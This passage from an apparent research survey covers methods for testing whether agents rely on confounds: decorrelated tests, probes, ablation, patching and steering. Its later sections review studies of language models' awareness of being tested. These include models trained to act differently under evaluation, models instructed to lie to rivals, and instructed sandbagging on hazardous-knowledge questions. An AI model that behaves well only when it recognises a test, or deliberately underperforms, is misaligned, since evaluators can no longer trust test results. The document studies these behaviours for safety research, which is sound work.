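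However, the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent chose A over B as σ(s_A − s_B). Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs. This suggests that a well-chosen set of tests can predict behaviour in untested combinations.

Agents also often continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents learned to value the second goal's shape much less than they otherwise would have. Agents that finish training on the same task can therefore rely on different features if their earlier training differed.

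### Incompetence can look like reliance

An agent may lose reward in a decorrelated test because it can't handle the new situation, so the loss doesn't by itself show that the agent relies on the confound. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner always visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down, which shows that it couldn't cope with the new images but not that it relied on the partner.

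When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own rewards. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Skilled behaviour that lowers the agent's reward is much better evidence of reliance on a confound than a low score alone.

Experimenters should therefore measure competence separately from the choice of goal. Langosco and colleagues counted how often CoinRun agents died or got stuck, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded how long agents took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random one. Some agents took much longer when the line was blue, so their choices in that test are weak evidence of their preferences.

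Another remedy is to make the task easier, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did with Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. Earlier work had found that agents used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, although saliency maps highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. One new version freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

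About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a changed version. Their average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. Deep-learning agents did much worse in most of the changed games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their evidence is good in Pong, where freezing the opponent's paddle removes one particular cue. It is weaker in a version of the road-crossing game Freeway in which all the cars stand still. An agent that has never seen a stationary car might fail because the game is unfamiliar, even though it is easier. Researchers can check for this by making a change that is just as unfamiliar but preserves the confound, such as recolouring the opponent's paddle in Pong while letting it follow the ball. If the agent copes with the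 new colour but not with the frozen paddle, it probably relies on the paddle's position.

### Redundant cues can hide reliance

Suppose a robot's two simulators differ in both floor colour and ceiling colour, and the robot uses either colour to tell which simulator it is in. Repainting only the floor may not change its actions, because the ceiling still provides the same information. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the robot's actions don't depend on which simulator it is in.

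The remedy is to change the cues both separately and together. With k cues that each take two values, there are 2^k combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. Experimenters can start by changing all the suspected cues at once. If the agent's actions change, they can restore the cues one at a time to find out which ones matter.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, address the similar problem of inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour. In their test, the experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still behaves the same way. An agent that travels through a level to get a coin should stop once the coin is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues note that the standard CoinRun agent continues to the end of the level even when the coin is right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

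But an agent can have several reasons for the same action, so guaranteeing one outcome may not change its behaviour. Ward and colleagues therefore formally define intention using the smallest set of outcomes that would change the agent's behaviour if all of them were guaranteed. They accept that checking every possible set is infeasible in practice.

### The test may miss the situations that matter

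A confound may affect an agent only in rare situations or late in an episode. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was usually worthwhile.

In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A test of 25 steps would not have shown this. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost the same as those trained on 200, probably because they had experienced periods without monsters.

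Experimenters can reduce the risk of missing an agent's failures by varying one feature systematically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in 122 versions of a maze with the same walls and starting position but different places for the cheese, and found where each agent could reach the cheese and where it failed. A test with only a few positions could easily have missed the failures.

When there are too many situations to try, an algorithm can search for those with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such searches to choose training levels, and the searches usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. Researchers could use the same method to test a finished agent, but they would need to know the highest reward possible in each level to calculate regret. In the keys-and-chests environment, estimating this from the agent's own best attempts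 sometimes made the search less useful than random sampling, because the agent rarely achieved a high reward there by chance. If the estimate is poor, a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the agent has none.

### Behaviour does not identify the probed direction

Suppose a probe decodes floor colour from an agent's activations, and repainting the floor changes the agent's actions. These two results don't show that the agent uses the direction the probe found. An agent can store the colour twice, as the corridor agent did. Repainting the floor changes every copy, and the policy may use one that the probe doesn't read.

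The experimenter can first check whether the probe's output changes with the floor colour on the same pairs of episodes. If it does, the experimenter can run the agent on the repainted floor and set only the probed direction back to its value from the original episode. If the original action probabilities return, this is evidence that the floor colour affects the agent's actions through this direction. If they don't, the agent still depends on the floor colour, but the experimenter has not found the part of the activations responsible.

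## What does removing the variable from the activations show, and when does it mislead?

An experimenter can find out which activations make an agent respond to the colour of the floor by editing the activations while the agent runs, without changing its situation. If removing the information a probe decodes changes the agent's behaviour, the agent probably uses the direction the probe found. The test can mislead if the variable survives elsewhere in the network or if the edit damages something other than the variable.

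### Four ways to edit activations

The simplest edit is to project out a direction. Let ŵ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, so that h·ŵ is how far the activations h lie along it. The experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and lets the rest of the network run on h′. Since h′·ŵ is always 0, the probe now gives the same output whatever the floor colour. In the corridor, with ŵ = (0, 1), the state (g, e) becomes (g, 0).

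Zero is not always a neutral value. If a network stores a grey floor as 0 and a blue floor as 1, setting that component to zero has the same effect as painting every floor grey. Setting the component to its average over many episodes is safer.

Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the variable along another. Concept erasure repeats the removal until new probes do no better than the baseline, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. Linear residualisation, which Kim and colleagues applied to X-ray features, instead predicts each activation from the variable's true value and subtracts the prediction.

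A second kind of edit sets whole units or channels to zero. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) did this in *How Do You Act?* to agents that controlled a cart or a pendulum. Removing 30% of the units in the first layer did not affect an agent that balanced a pole on a cart. When the agent had to swing the pole up first, most of these removals lowered its reward, but some made little difference and others raised it. Meyes and colleagues suggest that some units were unused or redundant, and that others had been competing. A rise in reward after an ablation is therefore not enough to identify a confound.

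The third method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network (the source) into another (the target). If the target's output moves towards the source's, the copied part affects the output. The copied values are also ones that the network really produces. When the source is the same episode with a repainted floor, the experimenter can copy a single direction:

h′ = h + ((h_source − h)·ŵ)ŵ.

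In the corridor this turns (g, e) into (g, −e), and the change in the action probabilities is the one that defines use.

Steering, the fourth method, adds a multiple of a chosen direction d to the activations: h′ = h + αd. The number α is the dose, and a negative dose moves the activations in the opposite direction.

| Edit | If the actions change | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction or units | Normal behaviour needed something in that part | The agent can manage without that part, but may normally use it |
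| Copying in activations from another run | That part is enough to change the action, given everything else in the state | The difference between the two runs in that part doesn't matter at that layer |
| Steering | Later layers respond to that direction | That direction, sign or dose has no effect |

Removal therefore tests whether a part is necessary, while copying and steering test whether it is sufficient. Their results can differ when a network stores a variable more than once. Suppose an agent's state is (g, e, e) and its weights are (2, 1, 1), so it acts exactly like agent B. If the goal is on the right and the floor is blue, it goes right 98.2% of the time. Reversing one copy of e lowers this to 88.1%, and reversing both lowers it to 50%. An experimenter who knew of only one copy would measure about a fifth of the full effect.

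### An agent that looks for cheese, some of the time

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of this kind on a game-playing agent. It uses a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of the 5,239 test mazes where it had to choose between the two.

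The corner is the confound here and the cheese is the intended goal. Editing the agent's information about the cheese can therefore show how to test whether the agent uses a variable, but it can't show that the agent relies on a confound.

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They moved the cheese around and saw by eye, without needing a probe, that 11 channels had high values at its position.

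They then ran the agent in one maze while replacing the values of these 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most likely action at the square where the two routes part changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both, this action changed in 11%. The 11% is the right baseline because it includes any disturbance from mixing two mazes. The difference of 29 percentage points is good evidence that the agent uses the cheese position encoded in these channels.

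A second test averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and also replaced 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels. But replacing them when the cheese had not moved still had 70% of the effect it had when the cheese had moved (0.88 versus 1.26). Mini and colleagues accept that position mattered less than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. The average is also a less sensitive measure than the choice at the fork, because it includes many squares where the best move is the same wherever the cheese is.

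The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. They picked a square away from the cheese and edited the activation at the corresponding position in one channel. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the chosen square, averaged over all squares. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the agent also tracks the cheese outside these channels.

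The edited agent didn't always go to the chosen square, and squares far from its route to the corner were the hardest to send it to. It was also least likely to reach real cheese on those squares. When activations were copied from another maze, the agent went to that maze's cheese position if it was near the corner, but generally went to the corner if it was far away. So the agent's choice depends partly on where the cheese is, even in mazes where it doesn't go to the cheese. A simple rule based on three distances, all involving the cheese, predicted whether the agent would reach it with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. An experimenter who only moved the cheese between distant squares might see the same route every time and wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the cheese's position.

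Steering with each vector changed the agent's behaviour in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the cheese was already in view and a stronger signal made no further difference. By contrast, adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Testing only the sign that had no effect could have made either vector seem irrelevant. The evidence that this agent relies on the corner still comes mainly from its behaviour, because no edit to the corner vector made it stop going there.

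### Readable parts that make little difference

In the maze agent, the activations that visibly encoded the cheese also affected the route. Three studies of other networks found a much weaker match between what is easy to decode and what affects the network's output.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* tested a 12-layer network that counts black shapes in an image. The network processes each patch of the image separately, along with a summary position (the CLS token) from which it reads the count at the end. The study copied activations, layer by layer, between images that differed by one shape. From the middle layers onwards, a probe could read the count from the summary position with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations at that position changed the prediction only in the final layers.

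A plausible explanation is that the network is still writing information from the image patches into the summary position in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite whatever the experimenter puts there. As the first section described, copying activations at the patches themselves worked in the middle layers but not in the final ones. Even the successful copies often transferred only part of the count. In one example, the researchers removed two of the three shapes in an image. Restoring the remaining shape's original activations then raised the predicted count from one to two, but never to three. The researchers checked 20 pairs of images and describe their account of the mechanism as preliminary.

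Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states, one more often than the other. Linear probes on the slower state predicted whether a Sudoku cell broke a row, column or box rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether a proposed maze route was valid with 95.7% accuracy. But projecting out the probes' directions affected the solutions only slightly, about as much as projecting out random directions.

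The slower state clearly mattered, since setting it to zero throughout cut the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. The removal result therefore shows that these probe directions had no special importance. It is weaker evidence that the network ignores rule violations, because the state has 512 dimensions for each cell and other directions may carry the same information.

Rodrigues and Kang next split the states into learned features, as Tiwari and colleagues had done for a language model. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. In a version of the network trained with a different method, the losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points. Without the random comparison, a loss of nearly 30 points would look like strong evidence that the selected features were especially important.

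In Tiwari and colleagues' study of true-or-false answers, by contrast, the probe's direction did matter, and the mismatch was among the learned features that make it up. Removing sixteen features that were both aligned with the probe and influential flipped more answers than removing sixteen chosen only for alignment, even though the influential set accounted for only 5.7% of the size of the activations and the other set for 13.9%. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the difference. Selecting features by a combination of alignment and how strongly they were active flipped the most answers, 17.6% compared with 12.1% for the influential set. The probe helped identify the features that mattered, but only when combined with information about the activations.

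### When an edit changes nothing

An edit can't show that a network ignores a variable if the variable is still there afterwards. Jayabahu (2026) gives a clear example in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions and should tell an ally the truth about it and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained some models to do this with rewards, gave others written instructions to do it, and compared models that did it perfectly. He removed the direction that a probe had found for the true bit to see whether the two kinds of model worked differently inside.

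In a test with questions from allies, both kinds of model scored 100% after the removal. Jayabahu treats this result as uninformative about whether the models used the truth direction, because probes could still decode the bit after the edit. In this game, the models must have used the bit, because they couldn't give allies the right bit every time without it, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the score that they ignored it.

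A variable can also remain in the activations in a form that no linear probe can detect. Suppose two units hold u and v, each equally often +1 and −1, and their product uv equals e. Every weighted sum of u and v predicts e with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so linear erasure has nothing to remove. A later layer can still combine u and v to recover e. This is why a small nonlinear network could still predict sex from X-ray features after sex had been linearly removed.

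Jayabahu's work includes a real example of this. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit from two quantities and a rule, such as "1 if P is holding fewer than Q". At layers 8 and 16, probes perfectly decoded which quantity was larger and the direction of the rule, but their AUROC for the bit itself was close to chance (0.44 and 0.53). By layer 24, that AUROC was 1. An experimenter who edited only layer 8 would find no bit to remove, even though later layers compute it.

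Later layers can also repair the damage. In the Sudoku network, setting the slower state to zero in the first of 16 rounds lowered the score by 6.8 points, while doing so in the last round lowered it by 26.0, probably because the network can rebuild much of its solution after an early loss. Agents can also recover by observing their surroundings again at every step. If an experimenter removes floor colour from the activations once, the next observation puts it back, so the experimenter has to remove it at every step, and from the agent's memory as well.

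The effect of removing information also depends on what replaces it. In Rodrigues and Kang's maze task, setting the faster state to zero throughout reduced the share of valid routes by 8.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the state from another maze at just one round, the fifth or later, reduced the share by 43 to 56 points. A wrong partial route apparently harms the network's performance much more than a missing one. Copying in a conflicting value is therefore often a more sensitive test of use than deletion.

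Other null results come from how the experimenter measures the edit's effect or chooses what to remove. In the same maze task, zeroing the slower state barely changed the share of correct cells but cut the share of valid routes by 32.5 points, because one wrong cell can break a route. Tiwari and colleagues found that the flip rate rose to 31% as they removed the first 96 influential features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126, because the last features removed had pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

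### When an edit changes the actions for another reason

An edit may remove information that the task needs along with the nuisance variable. The first section showed this for a probe direction that mixed the goal with the floor colour. Residualisation has the same problem, even though it uses the true floor colour and no probe. In the corridor's training data, a regression of the goal g on the floor colour e predicts 0.8e, so residualisation turns the state (g, e) into (g − 0.8e, 0). Agent A, which gives e no weight, then goes right with probability σ(4(g − 0.8e)). It is correct 69.0% of the time when g and e agree and 99.9% when they don't. Its accuracy in training falls from 98.2% to 72.1%, although it never used the floor colour. Fitting the regression on cases where g and e are independent avoids this.

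A second problem arises when an edit creates activations the network never produces by itself. Connections that normally have no effect (a dormant pathway) can then change the output. Suppose an agent's state is (g, e, e) and its weights are (4, 3, −3). The two copies of e always cancel, so the agent behaves exactly like agent A, and repainting the floor changes nothing. But if an experimenter sets the first copy to zero, the agent goes right with probability σ(4g − 3e), and its share of correct moves in training falls to 75.8%. The ablation gives the false impression that the agent uses floor colour.

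Replacing the first copy with one from another episode would cause the same kind of error, because the network produces each of those numbers but doesn't produce them together. The best protection is to repaint the floor before editing the activations. If repainting doesn't change the agent's actions in any relevant situation, an effect from the edit is probably an artefact.

An edit can also push the output in one direction regardless of the variable. Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 influential features from a model that had been instructed to answer incorrectly. Of 800 answers, 90 flipped, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The removal took away support for the answer "true" without making the model more honest. In an agent, removing a floor-colour direction might make it turn left more often on every floor, so the experimenter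 should report the change separately for blue and grey floors.

Steering is especially open to this problem because it usually adds the same vector every time. Jayabahu compared two directions for the true bit in a model instructed to lie to rivals. One came from a probe fitted only to questions from allies, where the true bit and the expected answer always match. The other came from a probe fitted to questions from both allies and rivals. The second probe decoded the true bit perfectly on both the trained and the instructed models in his main comparison. On a reward-trained model that always lied to rivals, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.006, so it ranked the cases almost exactly backwards.

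Yet steering with the worse probe's direction had the larger effect. In the instructed model, it moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% when the true bit was 1. The better probe's direction moved the share only between 37% and 52%, and had no effect when the bit was 0. The worse probe's direction may have had more effect because it partly encodes the answer the model is about to give. Jayabahu cautions that these tests can't separate use of the bit from a general push towards one answer.

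In the model that always lied, steering along the better direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at steering strengths larger than the typical activation. This null result is also limited because the model started with no truthful answers to rivals, so the test could detect only an increase in truthfulness.

### Controls

Four controls rule out most of these errors.

1. Proof of removal. After the edit, the experimenter trains new probes, both linear and nonlinear, on the edited layer and on every layer after it. Their scores should fall to the baseline. An AUROC well below 0.5 is not good enough, because a probe that ranks cases backwards still carries the information.
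2. Random edits of matched size. The experimenter removes the same number of random directions and checks that they change the activations by as much. In 512 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/512 of the squared length of the activations, whereas a probe's direction may account for far more. Matching only the number of directions can therefore make the control too mild.
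3. Preserved skill. The agent should still do well at parts of the task that don't involve the variable, such as avoiding walls. Tiwari and colleagues checked that their model still answered "true" or "false" after every edit, which it always did.
4. A positive control. The experimenter applies the same method, at the same layer, to a variable that the agent must use, such as the position of the goal. If removing that also changes nothing, the method is too weak to show that the agent ignores floor colour.

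The positive control should resemble the main test. Zeroing an entire state, as Rodrigues and Kang did, shows that the state matters and that the measure can detect damage, but not that removing a single direction could have revealed use of a variable. Jayabahu's questions from allies are a better control because answering them requires the bit. Removing the bit's direction left the answers unchanged, so the same removal could not have shown that a model ignores some other variable.

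## Do language-model agents act on what they encode about being tested?

For a language model, one form of environment identity is whether someone is testing it or using it for real work. Researchers call the ability to tell these apart evaluation awareness. This ability matters because developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in deployment. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still cause harm once deployed.

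Probes separate test prompts from ordinary ones in many models, although they may partly detect the style of the prompts. Whether models act on this information depends on the behaviour. Editing activations clearly changes how often some models say they are being tested. The evidence is much weaker for refusals and harmful actions. One attempt to undo deliberate underperformance by steering along a probe's direction failed.

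### Why being tested could become a confound

Training and testing look alike because, in both, prompts often follow a standard format and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the answer. Ordinary use mostly lacks these features.

Let e be +1 when a situation looks graded and −1 when it doesn't, and suppose the model should refuse a dangerous request either way. If every training situation looks graded, a model that refuses only when e = +1 gets the same reward as one that always refuses, so training neither favors the narrower rule nor corrects it. Adding a few situations that look ungraded may not help much, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem implies that a rule loses little reward if it fails only in rare training situations.

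Studies of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of training, show when evaluation awareness appears. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could already separate test prompts from real users' prompts in the base models, before any training on how to respond to users. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that the 32-billion-parameter model mentioned being tested much more often after a final stage of training, in which it earned rewards for answers that could be checked. So the models didn't need that final stage to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but it may have made them mention tests more often.

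### What the probes decode

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built one of the first probes for evaluation awareness, using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model two copies of each question about whether it was being tested, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and used the average difference in activations between the copies as the probe's direction. They used the probe to separate test-like from deployment-like prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset.

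| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 23 | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction at the same layer | 0.517 |

Neither length nor special characters alone can explain the probe's score, but the probe could still respond to other aspects of style, such as multiple-choice layouts or textbook wording.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used similar probes on 35 open-weight models. The best AUROC was 0.86, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The median depth of the best layer was 46% of the way through the network, which they take to mean that models encode the distinction early. But the best layer varied widely, from layer 1 of 31 in one model to the last layer in others.

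In both studies, the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same kind of prompts they used to score it, which favours layers that did well by luck. Luck can hardly explain a score of 0.816, but weaker results, such as 0.60 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, are hard to trust. For most of the models Nayan and colleagues tested, the average AUROC over all layers was close to 0.5.

### Benchmark style as a stand-in for being tested

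A probe can appear to detect tests when it only detects their usual format. If every test prompt is multiple choice and every deployment prompt is a casual message, a probe that recognises multiple choice has an AUROC of 1. If each format is as common in tests as in deployment, the same probe scores 0.5.

Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts that crosses the two variables in this way. They first asked the models which prompts came from evaluations. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's AUROC was 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on the crossed set, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models tended to call anything in benchmark format a test.

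Probes held up better, with the best layer in each of ten Gemma models scoring between 0.63 and 0.75 on the crossed set, so some of the signal may concern the situation and not just the format. But in four of the ten models, the best layer was at least 20 layers away from where it had been on the original prompts, and in one it moved from layer 46 to layer 2. We would not expect this if the probes had found one stable representation of being tested.

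Nayan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the representation of being tested doesn't depend on format. Their main evidence is a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But the rewrites only added a fixed instruction before or after each prompt, so they didn't remove any difference in style between test and deployment prompts. Nayan and colleagues also split the activations of the much smaller Gemma-3-1B-Instruct into learned features. Most of the features that differed strongly between tests and deployment responded to formatting, such as the layout of a question and its answer.

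Heidari and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by building their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they tested, while random directions stayed near 0.5. In Nemotron-49B, however, averaging the probe's score over the whole prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and later layers when the test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. This means the probe usually ranked the tests as more like deployment than the real users' messages. Heidari and colleagues accept that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark, but it should be the same for every test if the direction encodes being tested.

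Ignoring the sign of a probe's error is therefore risky. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) measures signal strength by how far the AUROC lies from 0.5 in either direction, so a backwards ranking would count as strong encoding.

Style may also explain some results on safety tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 100% of the prompts in one insider-trading test and 94% in a test of deliberate underperformance as test-like. It also misclassified real users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled a benchmark. The model may encode that the safety prompts are tests, or those prompts may only share formatting with others that the probe ranks as test-like.

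### Models trained to behave differently in tests

Researchers can check whether steering detects a model's use of test awareness by first building a model that depends on it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that described it as using type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector then made the model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. The experiment is a positive control for the method, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a dependence.

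*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a model that outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Adding a sentence to its instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker rate to nearly zero. Steering vectors were less effective. Weak steering can therefore mean that the vector captures the variable poorly, even when the model uses that variable.

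### Saying that it is being tested

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and sometimes remark that a prompt looks like a test. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe's score predicts these remarks. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated 3,000 answers per model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). For every model, at least 93.9% of answers were rated 0. The correlation between the probe's score and this rating was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was lower than the correlation for a random direction.

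With so few positive ratings, the test had little chance of finding a link. The ratings also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When GPT-5.4 used a looser scale from 0 to 100, it rated 57% to 67% of answers from the trained Olmo 3 models as showing awareness, compared with 3% to 6% on the stricter scale. Most of the extra cases were ordinary reasoning about a role or an instruction.

Steering nevertheless changed what the models wrote. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Pushing the other way did not reliably lower the rating, but the unsteered averages were all below 0.07, so they had little room to fall. Heidari and colleagues compared their probes with random directions but do not report doing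 so for steering. The steering direction also comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may simply make the model talk about evaluators.

Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work that found a larger effect in both directions in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Steering either raised the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested from 17.8% to 58.0% or lowered it to 0.8%.

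Feng and colleagues have the best evidence, because they edited individual neurons and used matched random controls. A neuron here is a single number in a layer that scales a fixed vector added to the activations. They chose the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where the model mentioned a test and the other sentences in the same reasoning. While the model generated new text, they held each chosen neuron at its average from the sentences that didn't mention a test.

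Doing this to 5,000 neurons reduced the rate at which the models said they were being tested to at most 1.4%. Without it, the rate was between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had little effect. This shows that QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 use these neurons to say that they are being tested.

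The effect on unspoken awareness is less specific to the chosen neurons. On prompts where QwQ-32B had not yet begun to reason, editing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the score of a test-awareness probe by 1.98, while editing random neurons lowered it by 1.07.

The concepts researchers use for steering also do not always have separate effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20b, features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased evaluation awareness about as much as features related to scheming did.

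### Recognising a test when asked

A model can also use test awareness to answer a direct question about whether a transcript comes from a test. Nayan and colleagues added their probe's direction at one layer in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and measured how well the models then separated test transcripts from real ones. The AUROC changed by at most 0.017, which is too small to show that the models use the direction. However, editing one layer may have too little effect if the information is spread over many layers.

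Their main results come from editing layers 4, 9 and 15 together in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Edit | Test transcripts called tests | Real transcripts called tests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 67.1% | 0.676 |
| Evaluation direction added | 85.2% | 82.8% | 0.552 |
| Random direction added | 71.0% | 57.5% | 0.685 |
| Evaluation direction subtracted | 51.8% | 46.3% | 0.601 |
| Random direction subtracted | 84.9% | 78.6% | 0.608 |

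As expected, adding the evaluation direction made the model label more transcripts as tests, and subtracting it made the model label fewer. But subtracting a random direction lowered the AUROC almost as much as subtracting the evaluation direction did, and for real transcripts, the evaluation direction moved the answers less than twice as far as the random one. These figures don't support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that random directions reproduced none of the effects. Overall, the results are fair evidence that one model uses the evaluation direction to judge whether a transcript is a test, but the effect is smaller than the headline result suggests.

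### Refusing harmful requests

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and found that average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader. If the models had refused the original requests because they thought they were being tested, saying that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Both statements may simply have made the requests seem more serious.

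Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "evaluation" raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled by 7.5 percentage points, while steering it in a random direction lowered the share by 2.5 points. Steering it towards "deployment" made it safer. The evaluation direction therefore affects refusals in this model, but the effect is the opposite of what we would expect if the model behaved well only when tested.

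Many models can recognise tests, but models that did so better tended to change their refusals less with the framing of a harmful request (correlation −0.79). This correlation remained after Nayan and colleagues controlled for model size.

Other work supports the expected answer, that models act on what they encode about being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem found in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) that steering test awareness significantly changed how reasoning models behaved on safety tasks, with different effects in different models. Feng and colleagues object that a steering vector for test awareness may also contain a direction that controls refusal directly. Steering would then change refusals even if test awareness played no part.

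Feng and colleagues found good evidence that the 5,000 neurons they edited in QwQ-32B to reduce test awareness also carry a refusal signal. Editing these neurons reduced refusals even when the model had never mentioned a test, and the loss of spoken remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the overall drop. To measure the overlap, they projected the refusal direction out of the change that their edit made to a layer's output, which left the refusal signal intact and kept the other changes. About half of the lost refusals came back while spoken awareness stayed low, so about half of the drop came from the refusal signal in these neurons. That leaves perhaps 40% to be explained by unspoken awareness or other side effects.

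Feng and colleagues have therefore shown that QwQ-32B uses these neurons when it refuses, but not that it refuses because it classifies a prompt as a test. A random control can't settle this, because random neurons carry little of the refusal signal. To attribute a change in refusals to test awareness, researchers would have to show that a vector for a closely related concept, such as general caution, doesn't have the same effect. Xu and Sun (2026) found this kind of overlap in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, where vectors meant to promote duty-based and welfare-based ethics moved the scores for both in the same way.

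### Underperforming on purpose

Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore its normal performance and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

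recovery = (accuracy after the change − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%).

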